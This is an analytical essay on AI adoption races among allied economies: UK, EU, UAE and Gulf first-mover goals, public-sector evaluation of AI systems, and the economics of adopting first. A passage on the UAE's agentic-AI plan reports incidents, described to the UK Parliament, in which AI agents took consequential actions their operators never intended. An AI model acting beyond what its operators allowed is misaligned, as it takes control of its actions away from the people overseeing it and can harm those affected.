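# First-mover goals for AI adoption among allied economies: speed and caution in the EU, the UK and the Gulf

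## What an AI adoption race is

In April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered ministries to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out sequences of actions by itself instead of only answering questions. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the UAE aims for its government to be the first in the world to use such systems on a large scale, and its leaders will judge ministers and directors general partly on their speed.

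An AI adoption race is a competition in which governments try to get their firms and public services using existing AI systems before other countries do. The worry is that a government in a hurry will relax its rules, or that its public buyers (the ministries, agencies, hospitals, police forces and councils that buy or commission AI systems) will start using systems before anyone has tested them properly. Some of the governments now in a hurry are on friendly terms with one another, and a race among friends may work differently from a race against enemies. Politicians use several of these terms loosely, so they need to be defined first.

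### Adoption, development and being first

Developing AI means making new systems, by training models and building the data centres they need, while adopting AI means using systems that already exist. A hospital that buys a scan-reading program from a foreign company is adopting AI without developing any. Kendall (2026), the UK's technology secretary, made this distinction in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*. She said Britain should not try to outrun the United States or China on data centres but could win the race to adopt AI. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) also names development and adoption separately, and its 13.5% figure for the EU is the share of businesses that use AI.

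The risks differ too. A developer in a hurry may skip safety tests on a new model. A welfare office rushing to adopt AI may use a model that already has millions of users for a job nobody has tried it on, and the model's good reputation elsewhere is weak evidence that it will do that job well.

A government can also aim to use AI widely without aiming to use it first. A first-mover goal is a public commitment to adopt AI earlier or faster than other countries, whether named or implied. The country or group used for comparison is the comparator. A plan to have AI in every hospital by 2030 is a goal of wide use, and it becomes a first-mover goal if the government commits to getting there before France. Kendall treated the two kinds of goal as one. She argued from history that the countries which gained most from earlier technologies adopted them "the broadest and the deepest", yet she drew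 from this the ambition for Britain to be the fastest adopter in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The fastest adopter can still have narrower use than others. If the share of firms using AI rises in a year from 10% to 20% in country A, and from 40% to 48% in country B, then A is the faster adopter but B still has the wider use.

The "first" in the EU's phrase "AI first policy" refers to how organisations should make decisions, not to Europe's place among countries. On the web page for its *Apply AI Strategy*, the European Commission explains the policy as considering AI as a possible solution whenever an organisation makes a strategic or policy decision, with careful thought for the benefits and risks.

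A first-mover goal could affect testing because the government no longer controls its own deadline. A government that aims for wide use picks its own date and can move it if a trial goes badly. If it aims to be first, the date depends on how fast the comparator moves, and another country may pull ahead during three more months of trials. This is only an intuition about incentives, and officials may not act on it.

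### Partners and competitors

In a single market, a company with approval for a product or service in one member country can sell it in the others under common rules. The EU's single market covers the 27 member states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and the European Commission says it guarantees the free movement of goods, capital, services and people. EU law sets detailed common requirements for some products. For others, national rules may apply, and free movement depends on mutual recognition, which means that a country must normally admit goods that companies lawfully sell in another member state (European Commission, *The EU single market*).

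The EU's AI Act sets common rules for AI across member states. It classes a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. High-risk systems must meet strict duties before sale or use, once those duties apply. Because the rules are common, no member state can get ahead by writing laxer product law of its own, but a system that slips through weak checks in one country can reach all of them.

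The Gulf Cooperation Council, whose members are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, has a different kind of common market. Under the Economic Agreement (Gulf Cooperation Council, 2001), members promised to treat each other's citizens and companies like their own in ten areas, including jobs, investment, property, tax and social services. They also promised a customs union and unified product standards, but the agreement contains no general rule that one member's approval of a product or service binds the rest. In October 2026 the council's secretary-general was still urging members to complete the customs union and the common market faster, according to Al-Madina's *تسريع استكمال الاتحاد الجمركي والسوق الخليجية المشتركة*. So on paper a Saudi firm can set up in Dubai as an Emirati firm would, but it can't assume that a Saudi approval for its AI system will be valid there.

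The UK, a G7 member, left the EU single market on 31 December 2020, though Northern Ireland still follows EU rules on goods, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The UK can therefore change its AI rules without its neighbours' agreement, but a British firm that sells in the EU must meet EU rules there.

"Ally" is used broadly here, and a race among allies means competition between countries linked by treaty, market or security ties. The term fits the UK and France, which share NATO and the G7, better than it fits the UK and the UAE, whose ties are mostly trade, investment and defence cooperation. Such partners compete for money, companies, skilled people and standing. Kendall boasted that British science and technology companies had raised more venture capital than those of France, Germany and Switzerland combined, and regretted that Britain loses good businesses to the United States.

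In a race against adversaries, by contrast, leaders present losing as a threat from a hostile power. One speech can invoke both kinds of race. In June, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026) repeated the G7 goal and also argued against pausing AI, on the ground that unnamed others would then exploit it according to "their interests and values, not ours". Such speeches make it harder to attribute a hasty decision to rivalry with allies.

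### How a public body evaluates an AI system

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing and review of a system before it affects people in live use. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, describes most of what this involves. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, adds an auditor's view. Little in either document is specific to Britain.

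The work starts with technical testing, in which engineers run the system on the kind of material it will process in use and count its errors. Expert users may also try to make it fail with difficult inputs, which testers call red teaming. These tests are necessary, but they do not show what happens when staff start using the system. Even an accurate, useful system can do harm if officers trust it too much, or go unused if they trust it too little.

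A pilot with a comparison group deals with that. Some staff use the system, others carry on as before, and evaluators compare the results. Because AI tools are digital, a department can control who has access, which makes random assignment easier than it would be for a new road. It can randomly choose who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use the tool. Where random assignment is impossible, it can introduce the tool office by office and compare how results change in offices with and without it. Someone also has to record how the old process performed before the tool arrives, because that may be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

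Officials describe a hypothetical case in *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*. A department randomly assigns grant officers to work with or without a program that flags possible fraud. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the program reject 10% and officers without it reject 5%, a difference of 1,000 applications. Successful appeals are no more common in the group with the program, so the evaluators conclude that the additional rejections were mostly right. That conclusion depends on a reliable appeals process, and the appeal figures leave out honest applicants who give up after a refusal.

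The National Audit Office advises managers to treat pilots as learning exercises, to expect some to fail, and to be clear about how they will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign them. It also warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls.

Evaluators then need to assess effects on people, particularly on different groups. A good average can hide bad results for a minority, for instance because the training data contained few people like them or because a disabled user can't operate the screen. Detecting this takes a large enough sample from each group, which small early trials rarely have. But a well-trained system may also be less biased than the officer it assists.

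In an independent review, someone who did not build, sell or sponsor the system examines the evidence. This could be an audit committee, a regulator or an outside researcher. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard requires central government bodies to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. These records help outsiders find a tool, but a reviewer will also want the test results.

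Monitoring after launch is the last step, but buyers have to plan for it beforehand. Suppliers replace models, staff change their habits, and some systems keep learning in use, so an old result may no longer describe the current system. In *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, officials recommend that evaluators state which model they tested and repeat the full evaluation when the system or its setting changes. They also point out that AI tools can go live quickly, which leaves less time to design an evaluation. This time pressure exists even where governments are not racing to adopt AI.

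### A test for "insufficiently evaluated"

A system is insufficiently evaluated if a public body has put it into live use and the answer to any of these four questions is no.

1. Did anyone test the system on the task it now does? Success on a general benchmark, in another agency or on an earlier version of the task is not enough.
2. Did anyone compare it with the existing way of working? Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the system improved anything or whether it replaced a process that made fewer mistakes.
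3. Could someone independent see the results? Publication is the plainest way, but full access for an auditor or regulator also counts.
4. Was the depth of testing in proportion to the possible harm? A tool that summarises meeting notes needs a light check. A tool that can hold up someone's income needs a controlled pilot and separate results for the groups most at risk.

How strictly to apply the rest of the test also depends on proportion. For the note-taking tool, a week of side-by-side use and a frank memo to the audit committee may be enough. The UK Treasury's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, gives priority to policies that are high-profile, risky or uncertain, or from which a lot can be learned. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* says many AI projects are likely to fit that description.

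If the records don't show whether a buyer evaluated a system sufficiently, the right answer is "unknown", because the buyer may have tested it well and published nothing. The test applies to the evaluation, not to the quality of the system. A ministry that runs an excellent trial, gets bad results and launches anyway has evaluated the system sufficiently but made a bad decision.

In a hypothetical example, a ministry receives 10,000 disability claims a month and buys a program that sorts them into claims to pay at once and claims for an officer to check. The check adds six weeks. The supplier tests the program on the ministry's past claims, and its results match the officers' decisions on 94% of them. One office then pilots it for two months, and the average wait falls from 30 days to 22. The national auditor receives all the results. After launch, the ministry also lets the program close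 claims with missing documents.

The tool fails the first question because the supplier tested it on sorting claims, but nobody tested it on closing them. It also fails on comparison. The pilot office took on temporary staff in the same two months, and there was no similar office to compare it with, so nobody can say what shortened the wait. It passes on independent sight because the auditor has everything. On proportion, the 94% agreement rate is misleading. It still leaves 600 claims a month on which the program's decision would differ from the officer's. If 800 of the monthly claims come from people with rare illnesses, and the decisions differ on 30% of those, then 240 of the 600 disagreements fall on 8% of claimants, while the rate for everyone else is under 4%. The ministry never checked whether some groups were affected more than others, and six more weeks of waiting can mean missed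 rent for a claimant without savings.

So the tool has not been evaluated enough, and the ministry could fix this with fairly ordinary steps. It could suspend automatic closure until it has tested this feature, randomly choose which offices get the tool three months early, and have officers recheck a random sample of claims from both groups of offices. The sample should include claims that the tool held back, because the people who made them may never learn why they are waiting.

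### The causal claim, step by step

The claim that adoption races lead to insufficiently evaluated systems combines several smaller claims, each of which could be false. Process tracing is a suitable way to test them, because the investigator asks what should be visible if each claim were true and then looks for it. A race could also lead to more evaluation. In the foreword to the *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the minister ties the G7 goal to public confidence that AI is safe. If a government believes this, being in a hurry gives it a reason to pay for more testing, since a public failure would delay it.

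1. Governments hold first-mover goals. Official commitments to beat named or implied countries, with a date or a measure attached, support this step. It is weaker if the goals turn out to promise only wide use, or if no money or deadline stands behind them.

2. Adopting first pays, or leaders believe that it does. Lasting gains for early adopters would give governments a real reason to hurry. Late adopters who catch up cheaply by learning from others' mistakes would be evidence against such a reason. A mistaken belief can still drive policy, so what ministers tell their own officials matters here as well as the economics.

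3. The goals change officials' incentives. The evidence to look for is appraisals, budgets or rankings that reward speed, and best of all an official who changed a decision because of them. If nobody below the minister answers for the goal, or if managers reward tested results as much as dates, the step looks doubtful.

4. Regulators relax. Delayed duties, new exemptions or lighter enforcement count in favour if they follow the goal and regulators give it as their reason. Changes that began before the goal count against, as do stricter duties that came after it. A regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised scheme in which firms test products under temporarily adjusted rules, could point either way: it may produce tests that nobody would otherwise run, or it may mainly excuse firms from duties.

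5. Public buyers test less. This can hold even if regulators stand firm, because a buyer can skip tests under strict rules that nobody enforces. Procurement records, evaluation reports and audits can show whether systems fail the four-question test. Failures alone prove little, since British officials wrote in *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* that few impact evaluations of AI existed at all. Testing would have to get thinner after a goal appears, or be thinner where the pressure is greater. Buyers who delay or cancel a system after a poor trial are evidence against.

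6. Competition among allies is the cause. Tight budgets, salesmanship by suppliers, domestic politics and fear of China could all produce the same haste. The best evidence would be a document in which officials cut a trial short to stay ahead of a friendly country, or a comparison of similar public bodies with and without a first-mover goal measured against allies. If bodies without such a goal test just as little, or if the hurried ones cite savings or hostile powers, this step fails even where all the others hold.

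## Which countries the adoption goals are measured against

Britain's first-mover goal dates from January 2026, when Kendall announced that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The legal news service MLex treated the aim as new in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026). The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written a year earlier by the technology investor Matt Clifford, makes fifty recommendations and discusses adoption at length, but does not promise to beat the rest of the G7. The finance minister, Reeves (2026), took up the goal in March in *Mais Lecture 2026*, and she and Kendall repeated it in June at a government summit on AI adoption.

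Elsewhere, the main texts are the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 and the UAE cabinet's order of April 2026 on agentic AI. By contrast, allies set goals together in two joint documents. In June 2025 G7 leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025). A week later NATO's leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which covers military technology in general, not only AI.

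| Document | Goal | Comparator | Deadline | Measure of success | On testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, action plan, January 2025 | Pilot AI quickly in public services, then scale it up | US and China overall; the EU on data-mining rules | None for adoption | None for adoption | Quick pilots, "robust evaluation", published results |
| Kendall, speech, January 2026 | Fastest-adopting country | G7 | None | None | Sandboxes for new products |
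| Reeves, lecture, March 2026 | Fastest rate of adoption | G7 | None | A rate, but of what is unclear | Temporary rule changes so that firms can test products |
| *Interim government response*, June 2026 | Fastest adopter | G7 | None | A starting point, no target | Trials in real workplaces; guidance on assurance |
| European Commission, Apply AI web page | Consider AI in strategic and policy decisions | None named | None | None | Weigh benefits and risks; testing facilities and sandboxes |
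| Dubai Media Office, April 2026 | First government to use agentic AI on a large scale | Whole world | April 2028 | 50% of sectors, services and operations | Phased rollout with continuous assessment |
| G7, leaders' statement, June 2025 | Speed up adoption in public services and small firms | None | None | None | General promises of transparency, fairness and accountability |
| NATO, Rapid Adoption Action Plan, June 2025 | Adopt new military technology faster | Hostile powers | Generally 24 months | Time to adoption | Accepts more procedural risk |

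No national government in the table both names its rivals and sets a date. The worry about first-mover goals was that another country's progress would set the deadline and leave too little time for trials. Britain names rivals but has no deadline that could cut trials short, unless ministers pass on a general sense of hurry. The UAE names no rivals but has a firm deadline, which its own cabinet chose. It could allow another six months of trials and would lose its claim to be first only if another government got there in the meantime.

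### How Britain came to measure itself against the G7

In the 2025 plan, Clifford mentioned the G7 only when discussing growth. The government wanted the highest sustained growth in the group, and he found it hard to see how Britain could achieve that without AI. Reeves uses the group in much the same way. In the Mais lecture, she compared Britain with G7 economies on borrowing, deficit reduction, productivity, investment and growth before she got to AI. The G7 looks like the British government's usual peer group for economic statistics, which is probably why the adoption goal uses it too. A minister can want Britain to rank first in the G7 without seeing Japan as a threat. But Reeves also wants Manchester, Liverpool and Leeds to match and then overtake Stuttgart, Turin and Lyon, so she does take competition with allied economies seriously.

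Kendall's target compares Britain with the other members of the G7, which are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, all of them allies. Taken by itself, the target oddly commits Britain to outpacing the United States on AI adoption but not China, which is outside the group.

Nobody has explained how Britain would judge whether it had met its goal. Kendall spoke of the "fastest adopting" country and Reeves of the fastest rate of adoption. As a starting point, the *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* reports that British businesses use AI about as much as businesses in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and that Britain ranks in the top 10 to 15 countries for use by individuals, on counts by Anthropic and Microsoft. Of those three European peers, only Germany belongs to the G7, and the response gives no comparison with business use in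 the United States, Japan or Canada. It also gives no international comparison for public services.

The measures that Kendall and Reeves attached to the G7 goal are mostly for firms: money for local businesses in the government's AI Growth Zones (areas set aside for data centres), advice and grants for companies, and free training for workers. Reeves added in her lecture that the government was applying AI "in the public sector too". But British businesses could become the fastest adopters in the G7 without any ministry changing what it buys, so the goal may have little effect on whether hospitals and councils buy systems that nobody has tested properly.

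The package announced in June puts more than £200 million behind the goal, half of it for grants that let firms try British AI tools in live operations. The G7 ambition appears only in Kendall's foreword to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The chapters set firm dates for specific tools. They promise that a tool for turning planning documents into data will reach all councils by spring 2026, and that a tool to help planners decide applications will be in regional trials by May 2026 and ready for national use in 2027. Ministers justify these dates by the need for quicker planning decisions and more housing. If a British official has cut a trial short this year, a deadline like these is a more likely reason than another G7 country's progress.

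It is also unclear whether the goal still stands. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished Kendall's department and brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce now leads adoption across the public sector. The press release that launched it neither repeats nor withdraws the G7 goal (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). In September Narayan told Parliament that Britain should develop, deploy and benefit from the most advanced AI and not watch the revolution "happen elsewhere" (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A month later he called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

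But the new government has not abandoned its predecessor's work on adoption. Officials were still updating the page for the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) in November. Business groups also still talk of a race. The British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) suggests that the race to adopt AI may matter more to Britain than the race to build it. One contributor, Raoul Ruparel of Boston Consulting Group, called his essay "Depth over speed", though its subtitle still refers to Britain becoming the first "AI Adoption Superpower".

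### Allies and "others" in British speeches

When the British ministers Reeves and Kendall talked about AI adoption, they wanted to beat the other G7 countries. They sounded more adversarial when they talked about who will own, shape or exploit the technology. Reeves warned in March against leaving AI to countries "whose values may differ from ours", and Kendall argued in June that a pause would leave it to "others".

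It is also unclear whether the "others" are hostile powers. Straight after her remark about values, Reeves warned against letting the market alone decide, with a "super-wealthy few" settling who gains and who bears the risk. In January Kendall had worried about relying too much on other countries for essential technology, and she recalled standing up to Elon Musk over sexualised deepfakes. Some of this may be unease about American companies, which would make the United States both an ally to outpace and one of the "others". Ministers leave the word vague, perhaps on purpose. An official hears both reasons to hurry in such a speech, and the text doesn't show which one moved her.

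The UK government's 2025 plan uses an even more mixed set of comparisons. In its foreword Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China. Clifford, in the plan itself, mostly compared Britain with friendly countries. It had 46,000 graduates from AI-related courses in 2022 against Germany's 32,000, but trailed Finland per head. He recommended learning from training schemes in Singapore and South Korea, and sharing computing power with "like-minded" countries. He also expected most advanced economies to be doing much of what he recommended before long, so he concluded that Britain would have to go further if it wanted to be among the biggest winners.

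Clifford wanted Britain's rules on text and data mining, which govern whether developers may copy protected works to train AI, to be "at least as competitive" as the EU's. In his account, the EU's approach supports innovation while letting rights holders control the use of their work, whereas Britain's rules were uncertain. A country can therefore fall behind an ally because its rules are unclear, and it may be able to catch up by clarifying them without weakening them.

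Two of the June texts come closest to describing a race only among allies, since neither mentions a hostile power. In the *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans*, officials warned that slow industries could lose ground to "faster-moving overseas competitors", meaning rival businesses, some of which are presumably Chinese. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves spoke of "new competition between countries" and said the winners would be those that get AI out of the laboratory and into use.

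These governments cooperate as well as compete. In December 2025 the G7 (2025) published *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a list of what members were doing to help their own and one another's firms use AI. Britain's entry includes £2 billion for its action plan and £11 million for AI assurance, meaning independent checks that a system works as its supplier claims. Seven weeks later Kendall announced that Britain meant to beat the other countries on that list. In April she promised at a defence think tank to work with other "middle power nations" on AI and global security, according to Holyrood's *AI is ‘defining currency’ of our age, says Liz Kendall* (2026). Countries racing an adversary have little room for such cooperation. Allies who share roadmaps can also share test results, so a late adopter in the G7 could avoid some trials by using another member's results.

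### Whom the EU is racing

The "AI first" policy is a rule for how organisations make decisions, not a first-mover goal. On its Apply AI page, the European Commission names no competitor, whether the United States, China or a member state. It writes about competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", by which it means depending less on technology from elsewhere.

The EU, like Britain, mentions America and China when it talks about building AI, but unlike Britain it has not chosen a group of countries to beat at using it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the view that America and China were already too far ahead and argued that leadership was still open. The AI Continent Action Plan, which followed in April, is largely about development. Its best-known promises concern large computing centres for training models and a tripling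 of data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

A separate EU programme, the Digital Decade, aims for three quarters of EU businesses to be using cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030. This target doesn't measure the EU against a rival. A firm that only rents cloud storage may count towards it, so it puts little pressure on anyone to adopt AI in particular. The first step of the causal claim is therefore weak for the EU as a whole. Individual member states may well want to beat one another, but the Commission speaks for all 27 and has no reason to encourage that in its strategy.

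"Buy European" is the part of Apply AI that most resembles a contest. The European Commission promotes it particularly for the public sector, with a focus on open-source systems. The competition is between suppliers, and many of those a European ministry would otherwise choose are American. A ministry that prefers a European product may get one with fewer users and a shorter record, which would need more testing before use. But if the product is open-source, independent reviewers can examine it more easily because they can inspect the code. Neither effect has much to do with speed, and a buyer who has to look for a European alternative may well take longer.

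The policy's call for "careful consideration" of benefits and risks imposes a mild constraint. It requires no test and no comparison with the old way of working, so a hasty official could satisfy it with a paragraph in a memo, though a cautious one could cite it to justify a long trial or a decision not to buy.

### Gulf goals and the claim to be first

The UAE's order has the firmest number of the national goals, but it isn't clear what that number measures. The Dubai Media Office writes of half of "sectors and services" in one place and half of "sectors, services, and operations" in another. A government that offers 400 services could hand the 200 simplest, such as reissuing certificates and renewing permits, to AI agents and truthfully report 50%. If it counted by spending or number of decisions instead, it would soon reach services that can lead to someone losing a job or a home. The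 loose measure gives officials a fairly safe way to meet a tight deadline, and whether they use it will matter more for testing than the deadline itself.

The stakes are higher than with most adoption goals because the cabinet wants AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Five months after the order, Narayan told the British Parliament about incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had all reported cases. These incidents happened in other settings, so they don't show how Emirati ministries will use agents. But they do show that testing whether an agent finishes its task is not enough, because it may also do things its operators didn't intend.

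The announcement names no country that might reach the goal first. It mentions no enemy either, though Reeves had begun her description of the world a month earlier with the conflict in Iran. Alongside the promise to be first in the world, it recalls that in 2017 the UAE was the first country to appoint a minister for AI, so the promise reads as one more in a list of firsts.

The UAE federal government's closest competitor to be first may be Abu Dhabi, the country's largest emirate. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 aims to make it the world's first "AI-native" government by the end of that period, before the federal deadline of April 2028. Both governments could claim to be first, because being AI-native is different from the federal goal of running half of services on agents, and neither term has an agreed definition.

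Saudi Arabia's 2020 national data and AI strategy aims to rank the country among the top 15 in AI by 2030. Outsiders can in principle check a rank, but it depends on who compiles the table. The strategy's other targets are for specialists, investment and start-ups. Most of this concerns developing AI rather than adopting it, so a Saudi ministry that bought no AI would hardly affect the result.

The Gulf goals therefore look more like claims to prestige than races, though the two overlap, because prestige attracts companies and skilled people, and Gulf states compete for both with one another and with London. Unlike a goal of being fastest, a claim to be first is one a government can make once, on a day it chooses, and nobody can take it away later. This gives governments a reason to launch visibly, but it also makes a public failure more damaging, since the whole value of the claim lies in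 other people's admiration. The announcement does not show whether the appeal of a visible launch or the risk of public failure matters more to a director general in Abu Dhabi, whose own appraisal depends partly on speed.

### What the texts promise about testing

The British, EU and Emirati texts contain no instruction to skip tests. In the UK government plan, Clifford recommended quick pilots, "robust evaluation" and publication of the results, and wanted departments to scale up only the pilots that had worked. A department that did all this would come close to passing the four-question test. His procurement advice is less reassuring, because he proposed easy access to small sums for pilots, with "bureaucratic controls" added only as the investment grows. That makes sense for protecting public money, but a £40,000 program that flags benefit claims for investigation can hurt more people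 than a £4 million system for managing office space.

Clifford also concluded that the government must be ready to "absorb some risk". He was writing mostly about investment, and he judged spending too little on AI to be much more dangerous than spending too much. But an official could quote the line out of context to support deploying AI before testing it.

The Emirati text has more about evaluation than its headline suggests. Ministries will introduce agents in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before wider rollout. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a guide for digital projects that calls for feasibility studies and pilots. The Dubai Media Office does not mention any comparison with the existing service or say whether anyone independent will see the results. These are two of the four questions, and the two that a government in a hurry could most easily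 drop unnoticed.

British ministers often cite the AI Security Institute, which has tested 30 of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's progress report. The institute does serious work on what general models can do and how they might be dangerous, but it doesn't tell a council whether a tool built on one of those models reads local planning files correctly.

In their joint statement, the G7 leaders name no rival and don't suggest that members should accept weaker evidence in return for speed. The body of the statement never uses the word "safety", which would have been surprising two years earlier, but the leaders still call for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI. They also attach conditions on human rights, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability to their promise to speed up adoption in public services. The statement contains very little on how anyone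 should test a system.

NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan is the only document in which governments openly agree to accept more procedural risk so that their forces can get new technology sooner, generally within 24 months. The declaration from the same summit names Russia as a long-term threat, and the allies are racing adversaries here rather than one another. One military plan can't prove that fear of an enemy makes governments less careful, because armed forces have their own reasons to complain about slow procurement, and procedural risk can mean lighter paperwork as well as fewer trials. But the contrast with the G7 goal counts against the claim that competition between allies also weakens testing. No minister has told British buyers to accept weaker tests in order to stay ahead of France. If that competition does reduce testing, it must do so through what officials think their superiors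 will reward, without any instruction.

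## Whether adopting first pays

A first-mover goal makes sense only if being first brings a country something it would not get by adopting well and coming second. Economists have studied this question for firms since the 1980s. Some of their findings apply to governments, but at least one classic first-mover advantage becomes a drawback when the government is the customer.

### From firms that sell to governments that buy

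*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), a review of research on pioneering firms, identified three main advantages. A pioneer can build a technological lead through experience and patents. It can acquire scarce assets before its rivals do, and it can keep customers who would find it costly to switch to a later brand.

Switching costs protect a pioneering company by making it hard for its customers to leave, and a government that buys AI is a customer. A tax office that rebuilds its casework around the first usable system will find it expensive to switch when a better one appears two years later.

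Learning is a better reason to adopt early. Officials who have worked with AI for two years know which tasks it does badly and which records need cleaning first, and they can't buy that knowledge from a supplier. But they get it by using the system, whether or not another country started earlier. A ministry also can't patent what it learns, and a friendly government may ask it to share.

Investment and skilled people are scarce assets in Montgomery and Lieberman's sense, since an engineer who moves to Dubai is no longer available in London. It is less clear that early public adoption attracts engineers, who probably care more about pay, visas and colleagues than about which government first used AI agents in its permit office. A start-up looking for its first big customer might care, though it would consider how much the government buys as well as how soon.

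When other countries copy a country's standard, its firms avoid the cost of adapting to foreign ones. But a country can write standards without using AI widely. The EU, for example, has its AI Act, but only a small minority of its businesses use AI.

The remaining benefit is prestige, which does depend on being first. Few people, for example, could name the second country to appoint a minister for AI.

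Montgomery and Lieberman also listed the advantages of following. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, wait until uncertainty about the technology and the market is resolved, and enter with newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change. A government that follows can therefore pay less for a better system and learn from another government's mistakes, such as those in its welfare offices. Following may even be easier for governments than for firms, because allies can share bad results that companies hide from competitors.

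The record of pioneering firms is poor. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1993 study in which Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Earlier researchers had missed this because they left failed firms out of their samples and counted surviving followers as pioneers. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first lowered long-term profits on average. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers do better where the market and the technology change slowly. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks, for example, lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. The AI market and its technology are also changing quickly.

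There are exceptions, such as social media platforms that become more useful as more people join. Lieberman concludes that being first is better "in some circumstances". These studies are about companies selling products, so they are only indirect evidence about ministries, but ministries lack some of the advantages those companies had.

### The value of waiting

Followers gain partly from information, and economists can put a value on that. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys the models, beginning with one that Richard Jensen published in 1982. In Jensen's model, a firm doesn't know whether a new technology is profitable. In each period it receives a good or bad sign and revises its estimate, adopting once its confidence passes a threshold. Related models show that this threshold should be higher than the break-even point, because a firm that waits can still adopt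 later or decide not to.

Suppose a ministry can buy a system today for 30. The system has a 50% chance of working, in which case it will bring 80 over its life. Otherwise it will bring nothing. Buying today is therefore worth 10 on average (half of 80, minus 30). A year's trial would show whether the system works. By then the price will have fallen to 25 and the remaining benefit to 70, so the ministry will either buy and gain 45 or decline to buy and lose nothing, which is worth 22.5 on average before the cost of the trial. If the trial costs less than 12.5, the ministry should wait. Even with a free trial, it should buy at once if it is more than about 86% sure that the system works.

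If there is also a prize of 15 for being first, which the ministry wins by launching today and loses by waiting, buying today is worth 25 and the ministry skips the trial. The confidence it needs to buy today drops from 86% to 43%, so it will buy a system it thinks will probably fail. If it wins the prize only when the system works, the required confidence is 60%, and at even odds the trial is again the better choice. A first-mover goal is therefore much more dangerous when ministers get credit for a launch than when they get credit only if the system works.

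Slow adoption can be a sign of skill, so a ranking by adoption speed can place skilled firms near the bottom. Hoppe describes a study of circuit-board manufacturers by Allen Weiss, who found that firms with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt a new assembly technique early. Jensen had predicted this with a model in which a firm that is good at gathering information gains more by gathering some before it commits.

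### How fear of being beaten brings adoption forward

In the ministry's case, the prize was available on one particular day. When two adopters want the same prize, each has to guess when the other will move.

Jennifer Reinganum set out the basic trade-off in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). A firm that waits loses profits but may pay less for the technology later, and it must also consider what its rival will do. In her model, two firms fix their adoption dates in advance, and the one that adopts earlier earns more.

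Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled firms that can't commit in advance to an adoption date and can react immediately to each other's moves. The cost of adopting falls over time, and the first to adopt gains more than the second. Each firm would like to go first at the ideal moment, but if one plans to do that, its rival does better by going slightly earlier, which gives the original firm a reason to go earlier still. This continues back to the date at which the higher cost of adopting early cancels the advantage of being first, so leading is worth no more than following.

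The same logic applies to two countries when time is counted in whole years. Each country gains 10 a year from using a system until the end of year 10. Adopting costs 60 in year 0, 42 in year 1, 30 in year 2 and 25 in year 3. For simplicity, a gain in a later year counts as much as one today.

| Year of adoption | Benefit from use | Cost of adopting | Net result | Net result with a prize of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
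| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 1 | 90 | 42 | 48 | 63 |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 3 | 70 | 25 | 45 | 60 |

A country on its own adopts in year 2, for a net benefit of 50. Suppose that the first of two countries to adopt wins a prize of 15, and that neither wins it if they adopt in the same year. An unchallenged first mover would still choose year 2 and get 65. But if country A plans to do that, country B can adopt in year 1 and get 63, which is better than the 50 it would get without the prize. Anticipating this, A does better to adopt in year 0 and get 55 than to let B win and get 50. B then has no reason to hurry, so it adopts in year 2 and gets 50.

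So A pays 60 for a system that would have cost it 30 two years later. It ends up with 10 less than the unchallenged first mover and 5 more than the country it beat. It gets this extra 5 only because the countries move in whole years. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proved that when the time steps become very short, the leader's expected gain shrinks to what the follower gets, as Fudenberg and Tirole had argued.

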